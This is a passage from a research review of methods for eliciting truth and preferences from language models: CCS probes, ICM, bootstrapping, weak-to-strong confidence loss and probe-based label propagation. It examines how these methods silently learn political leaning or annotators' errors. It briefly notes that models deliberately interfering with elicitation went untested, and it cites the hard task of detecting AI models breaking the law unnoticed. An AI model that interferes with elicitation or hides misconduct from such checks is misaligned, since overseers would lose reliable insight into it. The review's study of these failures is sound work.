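The first probe mislabels half of the political statements, while the second labels them all correctly. Both rank every number comparison correctly, because the leaning term is zero there, so both have an AUROC of 1 on the easy task and the ensemble gives them equal weight. The CCS loss doesn't separate them either. If the Yes and No versions of a statement get opposite scores, the loss depends only on how far the scores are from zero, and those distances are the same in both columns when each kind of statement is equally common.

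The supervised loss in the first remedy favours a larger value of a, which makes the probe more confident about the numbers. But the loss does not depend on b, so b can remain larger than a even after training raises a.

If a person marks one false left-wing statement from the real task as False, a probe of this kind can match that label only if a is larger than b, a constraint that no number comparison can provide. Marking a true right-wing statement as True has the same effect, but labels on true left-wing and false right-wing statements don't show which term is larger. When truth and leaning are unrelated, about half of randomly chosen statements are informative. A real probe has thousands of weights and would need more labels, but the kind of label would matter in the same way.

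Easy labels might therefore work better if they came from politics too. A user could label a few well-known falsehoods and a few well-known facts from each side without expertise on the disputed statements. Canavan and colleagues didn't try this. They added other easy datasets to the number comparisons, and in early tests on the arithmetic problems the results were similar.

The calculation also assumes, generously, that the model represents truth the same way for numbers and for politics. If it doesn't, a probe could learn to recognise correct comparisons without being able to tell true political claims from false ones. A comment under the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, which previewed the later study, warned that training on easy data works less well when the easy data differ too much from the hard data.

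### Gold labels from the task itself

To set an upper limit, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on gold labels from the task itself and also used such labels in a few-shot prompt. The labelled LIAR examples include false left-wing statements and true right-wing ones, so they directly contradict the rule of judging truth by political leaning.

Such ceilings help distinguish missing knowledge from a failed search. An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the knowledge to judge whether a politician's unemployment figure is right, in which case no anchor will elicit the answer.

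The ceilings measure how much performance is lost without any supervision, but not how many labels would be enough. Canavan and colleagues compared methods with no gold labels to methods with plenty, and tested nothing in between. A user with little time would want to know how much five or ten labels on the real task would help, especially if those labels fall on statements where correctness and leaning conflict.

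### Confidence about contested values

Canavan and colleagues also mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. GPT-4o mini had rewritten these claims so that, unlike LIAR statements, none could be objectively right or wrong. Llama 3.1 70B should have scored correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and the political claims in between.

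The researchers measured how much of the variation in the scores came from arithmetic. With G for the arithmetic scores and P for the political ones, relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²].

The measure is close to 1 if all the political scores lie near the average arithmetic score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the arithmetic ones. Every method without gold labels stayed below 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. Their scores were therefore about as confident on political questions, such as those about gun rights, as on arithmetic.

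A low value can arise in two ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, that bootstrapping ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. This is the more worrying failure for anyone who wants to elicit a subjective concept. In the other, some unsupervised methods had simply learned to tell mathematics from politics, which pushes the two averages apart. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this failure is partly due to their artificial mixture.

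That doesn't necessarily mean the model holds liberal views. The prompt ended with "I think this claim is" without identifying the speaker, so a base model could only predict what some typical writer would say next. Bootstrapping then made those predictions consistent. A prompt that names a group, as in the experiments with countries and parties, at least specifies whose view the labels should match.

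The same difficulty arises in the informal run of ICM on everyday moral dilemmas that a commenter described under Wen and colleagues' announcement. The labels separated restraint and self-care from assertive risk-taking for a moral end, and thoughtful people could favor either.

A model's high confidence about contested claims also makes it harder to decide which questions people should label. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues asked about the least predictable label. This method would miss a uniform set of liberal answers, just as it would miss a confident stereotype. A user who cares about contested values should therefore choose some questions by subject, however confident the model is.

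A supervised probe trained on gold labels did produce roughly the wanted pattern. The researchers had trained it to give political claims a score of 0.5, and in the few-shot prompts they labelled such claims "indeterminate". An annotator can use this label without taking a side on gun rights, because it only marks the question as one that depends on people's values. Annotators who disagree about the answer might still agree on that, so these labels could be an easy form of human input to collect for contested concepts.

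### Failures that nobody would notice

The researchers could see what had gone wrong on LIAR because they had labels for both correctness and leaning. A method that sorts these statements perfectly by leaning is right about correctness half the time, so with correctness labels alone it would look like random guessing. Without any test labels, the user would see only an orderly set of answers and no sign of a problem. Canavan and colleagues call this silent failure. Their example is a system that looks for AI models breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody can supply the correct answers for that task, and the fault may stay hidden until it causes serious harm.

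Some checks don't require knowing the correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend changing the prompt and measuring whether the labels follow a feature that isn't knowledge. To test whether the method is following the professor, a user could keep both solutions, switch only the answer that the professor supports, and see whether the label switches too.

A user can't switch a statement's political leaning without changing the statement, but people can often recognise leaning even when they can't judge correctness. A user could label twenty statements by leaning and compare these labels with the method's. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on fifteen or more statements only about 2% of the time, whereas a method that follows leaning 80% of the time would reach fifteen in about 80% of checks. High agreement suggests that the method is following leaning but doesn't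 prove it, because one side may make more false statements in some collections. The user must also already suspect leaning to run this check.

The published results could overstate or understate how well these methods would work in practice. For probes, Canavan and colleagues chose the network layer where CCS worked best on unmodified arithmetic, and for fully unsupervised probes they chose the score direction with the higher AUROC. Both choices rely on correct labels that a real user wouldn't have. Canavan and colleagues also didn't consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

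However, they list several approaches they left out, including fine-tuning, stricter consistency conditions, and weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable supervisor. The experiments on political statements, comments and altered arithmetic problems all used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On TruthfulQA, ICM came closer to gold labels with a larger model, so correctness may become easier to find as models grow. Political leaning could also become easier to find, and nobody has repeated the LIAR experiment across model sizes to compare the two effects.

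## Mixing the model's own labels with weak or scarce human labels

A user might label examples from the real task, since labels from an easier one may not rule out the wrong concept. Many of these labels will be wrong if the task is hard, and if it is a matter of taste, they may be right but few. A developer can discard them, combine them with the model's own labels, or use them to train a program that labels the remaining examples. The choice depends on whether the person or the model is more likely to be right when they disagree.

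### Annotators who were barely better than chance

Wen and colleagues discarded human labels on the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs, and 53.8% of their answers were correct. That fits 129 correct answers out of 240, and guessing would give about 120. Prompting with these labels did much worse than prompting with gold labels. Fine-tuning on labels from ICM, which did not use the annotators' answers, gave 79.7% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for gold labels and 77.0% for labels from GPT-4o.

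Wrong labels may not explain the whole gap, because Wen and colleagues don't say whether the prompt with gold labels also contained only 48 examples. ICM's result is also uncertain, because Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce it with the published code.

Still, human labels that follow the wrong rule can be worse than no labels, because they are evidence for a different concept. Suppose the annotators mostly chose the post about technology, and that this rule matches 40 of 48 labels while the true answers match only 26. If the model assigns a 90% probability to each label matching whichever rule the annotators used, the labels favour "about technology" by a factor of 9¹⁴, or about 23 trillion to one. Without labels, the model would have only the task description, which names the right concept. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published an analysis of what the annotators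 relied on.

Random mistakes would do less harm, because they don't point to any particular pattern. ICM's logical consistency check can't distinguish random mistakes from systematic ones. The annotators never contradicted themselves about which post in a pair was the man's, so all their labels passed the check.

### A loss that lets the model disagree

An older approach keeps the weak labels but gives the model's own predictions increasing weight as training proceeds. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the people. In most tasks, they fine-tuned it on gold labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those weak labels.

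Their auxiliary confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the large model's probability that an item is True, f_w is the probability given by the weak label, and f̂ is the large model's own prediction rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the prediction equals its target. The two terms combine into one, so training moves f towards (1 − α)f_w + αf̂.

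Suppose the weak label gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being True, and the large model gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1.

| Weight α on the model's own view | Target | Effect on the prediction of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | Moves towards False |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | Moves towards False, but less far |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | Stays True with less confidence |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | Becomes slightly more confident |

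During the first fifth of training, α rises steadily from 0 to 0.75 for the largest models and to 0.5 for the others. Once α reaches 0.5, after about 13% of training for the largest models, no weak label can move the target to the other side of one half. From then on, weak labels can overturn the model's own label for an item only indirectly, by changing what the model learns from other items.

The program sets the rounding cutoff so that exactly half of the items in the batch count as True. A prediction of 0.8 would therefore round to 0 if most of the others were higher. This suits the balanced datasets in the study, but a user who likes only one reply in ten would need a different cutoff.

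### Large gains on language tasks, small ones on preferences

Burns and colleagues measured success by the share of an accuracy gap that the large model recovers. The gap runs from the weak model's accuracy to the large model's accuracy with gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues later used a similar measure for simpler alternatives to ICM.

| Task | Share recovered by ordinary training on weak labels | Most successful addition |
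|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | About 25% (median) with the smallest supervisor and the largest model | Confidence loss, which raised this to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Human preferences between ChatGPT replies | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the text of the replies first, which added 10 to 20 points |

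The confidence loss helped most when the large model was far more capable than its supervisor, but with smaller gaps it was sometimes slightly worse than ordinary training. Four of the 22 language datasets came from ETHICS, the collection of moral judgments on which ICM did well. Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their detailed results, so readers can't tell whether the results for moral judgments were similar to those for the factual tasks.

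The low figure for human preferences matters most for subjective concepts. Burns and colleagues report no result for the confidence loss on this task and list the difference between preferences and language tasks as an open question. Salience may partly explain the difference. The extra training on the replies used no preference labels, but it probably made features of good and bad replies easier for the model to use. Stopping the training at the best moment helped further and brought the recovered share to between 30% and 40%, but choosing that moment required gold labels.

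Another possible reason is that the gold labels came from many people with different tastes. A more capable model can work out the answer to a factual question that a weak labeller got wrong, but it can't work out which of two acceptable replies a particular annotator preferred without knowing something about that annotator.

### Mistakes that a model can easily copy

How much a model can learn from weak labels depends on what kind of errors they contain, not just how many. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. When they flipped labels at random, the large model could ignore the noise and became much more accurate than its labels. When the errors followed an easily learned pattern, such as mislabelling the longest texts, the model quickly learned the errors too.

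An extreme version added a sentence to every item stating the weak label, so the model only had to repeat it. Ordinary training recovered 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20% on the unmodified tasks, and the confidence loss recovered about 5%, down from 80%. The added sentence resembles the professor's opinion that misled unsupervised methods on arithmetic problems.

Human errors could be closer to this extreme than to random noise. Language models learn from text written by people, so they can probably predict common human misconceptions better than they can predict the mistakes of a small model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their results too optimistic. Their weak labels came from models, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about mixing a model's labels with human labels.

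Another experiment suggests how a large set of weak labels could be combined with some good ones. A linear probe trained on gold labels was 72% accurate on average across several language tasks. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe raised this to 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning on gold labels directly. The weak labels made the concept easier to read from the activations, even though many of them were wrong. A user might therefore fine-tune the model on cheap, unreliable labels, then train a probe on careful ones to identify the concept precisely. The experiment used enough gold labels to train an ordinary probe, so it doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

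### How later methods divide the vote

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence loss on preference judgments about which replies are harmless, with GPT-2 series models, and found only a small gain. The researchers kept α at 0.2 because their small batches made the extra term unstable. At that weight, a firm weak label always outweighs the model's own label, so the result is little evidence of what happens when the model's label has the larger weight.

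Several newer methods use human labels to decide how far to trust the model's. Rahman and Caragea (2025), in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, had a language model label a large collection of texts and trained two small classifiers on a few human-labelled ones. Over successive rounds of training, they tracked the probability each classifier assigned to the language model's label. If the average probability is c and the standard deviation is v, one classifier weights the item by c + v and the other by c − v. A label that consistently gets a high probability from both classifiers gets a high weight from each. With an average of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.4, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so doubtful items influence one classifier but hardly affect the other.

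This method was more accurate than the language model's own labels on four of five benchmarks. The benchmarks were ordinary tasks, such as sorting news by topic or judging whether a film review is positive, where a few human labels and the model's labels are both attempts at the same public answer.

Methods designed for preferences differ in how long human labels influence training. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes a method that uses a small set of human comparisons to find a score above which a reply counts as good, then labels other replies by that threshold. During training, it gradually shifts weight from the human comparisons to its own labels. The paper reports a significant advantage over existing methods when human comparisons are scarce. However, the schedule assumes that the model's labels become more reliable as training goes on.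 If the model has learned an unusual preference incorrectly, the user's corrections have less and less effect on training.

*PerSPL* (2026) handles individual users more cautiously. It first trains a reward model only on comparisons that users have labelled. Each later round trains on both those comparisons and labels from the previous round's model, with fixed weights on the two loss terms. To predict each user's preferences, it converts the model's scores using a calibration fitted only to that user's own labels. It resets the reward model to random values before every round, so an early mistake can persist only through the model's labels.

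These safeguards help the user's labels influence the shared reward model but can't guarantee that they outweigh the language model's own labels. If a user has labelled 20 comparisons and the language model has labelled 2,000, a consistent pattern in the larger set could still dominate what the reward model learns.

### Spreading five hundred labels over fifty thousand pairs

Another approach treats the human labels as correct and uses them to label the rest of the data. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe on up to 500 labelled pairs of replies. The probe scores each reply from the model's activations at the end of the reply. It then labels up to 50,000 new pairs by marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred, and the language model trains on these pairs.

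The probe's labels were right about 58% to 62% of the time on HH-RLHF (a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless replies), 60% to 63% on UltraFeedback and 75% to 79% on Nectar. Small models that judged the replies directly did no better than chance, so the activations contained information about preferences that these models' answers didn't show.

When each method had 500 human labels, spreading the labels to unlabelled examples usually worked better than training on them directly. On HH-RLHF, another language model compared the resulting assistants' replies to 500 prompts, with ties allowed.

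| Model | Spread labels won | Direct training won | Lead of spread labels, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | +18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | +3.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | +0.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 |

Only the advantages for Qwen 14B and Llama 3B are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The probe with 500 labels still won more often than direct training with 1,000 for four of the five models. With 2,500 labels, direct training won for all five. In this test, spreading 500 labels therefore helped roughly as much as collecting another 500 to 2,000.

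Fewer labels may still help somewhat. One model's performance began to rise after about 100 labels, improved most between 250 and 500, and rose only slightly beyond 500.

### Training on labels that are often wrong

A probe with 60% accuracy mislabels about 20,000 of 50,000 pairs, so the training method has to tolerate errors. Galatolo and Beloucif compared four methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called IPO. Let h measure how much training has raised the log-probability of the supposedly better reply relative to the worse one. In their usual forms, the two losses are

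DPO: −log σ(βh)

IPO: (h − 1/(2β))²,

where σ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a setting, here 0.1. DPO can always lower its loss by increasing h, even if the label is wrong. IPO aims for h = 5 and penalises the model for going further, so a wrong label can do only limited damage.

Galatolo and Beloucif's published results are more mixed than their conclusion that IPO tolerates wrong labels best. The table shows how many of 15 model-dataset combinations gave the probe's labels more wins than losses, leaving out ties.

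| Training method | Against the original labels (up to 50,000) | Against random labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| IPO | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| CPO | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| KTO | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

IPO is the only method with which the probe's labels often beat the original ones, but they also did worse than random labels in 12 cases. Good labels can't explain both results. More likely, IPO training was unstable in these runs, since some of the models it produced wrote degenerate text. With the other three methods, the probe's labels usually fell between random and original ones, as expected from labels that are partly right.

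To check the automatic judge, people compared about 250 pairs of replies, roughly 40 for each of six comparisons. They preferred the Llama 3B model trained with IPO on the probe's labels to the one trained on random labels, by 53% to 26%. The automatic judge had given the opposite result, 54% to 28% in favour of the model trained on random labels, so the result for IPO is unclear.

DPO can be made more tolerant of wrong labels by treating each label as wrong with some probability ε. The loss is then lowest at h = log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β, which is about 4 when ε is 0.4. On the smallest model, DPO with this setting lost to the original labels 33% of the time, down from 63%. Most of the difference became ties, and wins rose only from 17% to 25%.

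An alternative, filtering the labels by confidence, brought only marginal gains. Burns and colleagues also found that keeping only the most confident weak labels helped when accuracy was around 60% but not when it reached 70% or 80%. A confidence cutoff may not transfer between datasets either. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), small models trained on four preference datasets showed similar patterns of confidence, but a model trained on a fifth showed a noticeably different one.

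The probe's errors may also be unusually easy for the model to copy, because the probe is a weighted sum of activations the model already computes. Burns and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a stronger probe could imitate a weaker one exactly, and the stronger probe became hardly more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If so, increasing the number of pairs from 50,000 to 500,000 would train the model to match the probe's labels more closely, including the mistaken ones.

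### When assistant training hides an unusual preference

Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, which records people's preferences between replies along with their backgrounds. They grouped the conversations by the participants' age and location and compared the average activations for preferred and rejected replies. The two averages differed clearly in the base models, but the difference was much smaller or absent in the assistant versions. On the mainstream datasets, assistant training instead increased the difference by up to 40%.

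This suggests that assistant training strengthens the preferences it teaches and weakens others. It would also support Mahbub and colleagues' decision to label national opinions with a base model. But the paper's word "erased" may be too strong. A probe trained on labels might still work when the averages are closer together, and the paper doesn't report probe accuracies for PRISM before and after assistant training.

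In a follow-up, Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24 and used it to label about 27,000 pairs from the whole dataset. They compared a model trained on the probe's labels with one trained directly on all the labels available for that group, and measured how closely each model's replies resembled those in the group's data. In their results, the model trained on the probe's labels came closer in six of eight cases, although they report seven in the text. Both exceptions used DPO. The measure covers only similarity of wording and content, so it can't establish that young Africans would prefer the new replies.

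### When to trust the person over the model

Suppose a person labels a two-option item correctly with probability h, the model does so with probability c, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the model is right are

[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − h) / h].

The model is therefore more likely to be right only if c is larger than h. The first row below uses rounded accuracies from the blog posts, and the other rows assume that people misreport their own taste 5% of the time.

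| Case | Person correct | Model correct | Chance that the model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which post a man wrote | 54% | 80% | 77% |
| A user's private taste | 95% | 70% | 11% |
| The same taste, with the model 90% sure | 95% | 90% | 32% |

When the model confidently disagrees with an annotator about who wrote a blog post, the annotator is usually wrong, because authorship is a matter of fact and the annotator has no special access to it. For a private preference, the correct label is whatever the user actually prefers, which the user knows best. The model should therefore defer to the user even when it is rightly 90% sure of a different answer. But if the confidence loss gives the model's own view a weight of 0.5 or more, the user's label never decides such an item.

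Burns and colleagues designed the loss so that a model would learn what its supervisor intended without copying the supervisor's errors. Their broader plan explicitly sets aside hard questions about human values. On a matter of taste, the supervisor uses the label to express a preference, so there may be no separate intention for the model to recover.

Overall accuracy can hide the loss. If a user's choices match the majority's on 80 of 100 pairs, a model that always predicts the majority's choice is 80% accurate. It would score the same if it had never seen the user's labels, and it has lost everything that distinguishes this user from others. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately on the pairs where the user and the unaided model disagree, which in this example are the 20 pairs where the model would score zero.

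The same problem affects how to interpret disagreement between annotators. Galatolo and Beloucif note that annotators agreed on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, and treat this as a ceiling that their probe approaches. That is reasonable if the annotators are all judging the same quality. If they have different tastes, each could be perfectly consistent while agreeing with the others only 63% of the time. A probe trained on one person's labels could then predict that person's choices with much more than 63% accuracy, which a probe trained on everyone's labels could not do.

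People make slips, especially when they compare long replies, and asking again is an easy way to catch them. In the last row of the table, the model has a 32% chance of being right. If the user gives the same answer a second time, and slips are independent, that chance falls to about 2%. The user needs to recheck only the pairs where their answer and the model's label disagree. They should see each pair afresh, without the model's label, because people who know that the model disagrees may simply give in.

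Some preferences also rest on factual beliefs. A user may choose a reply about a medicine because it seems accurate, when it gives a dangerous dose. The model could be right about the dose, but that wouldn't make it a better judge of which style of reply the user likes. Asking separately whether a reply is accurate and whether the user likes its style would make it possible to use the model's labels for accuracy and the user's for style.
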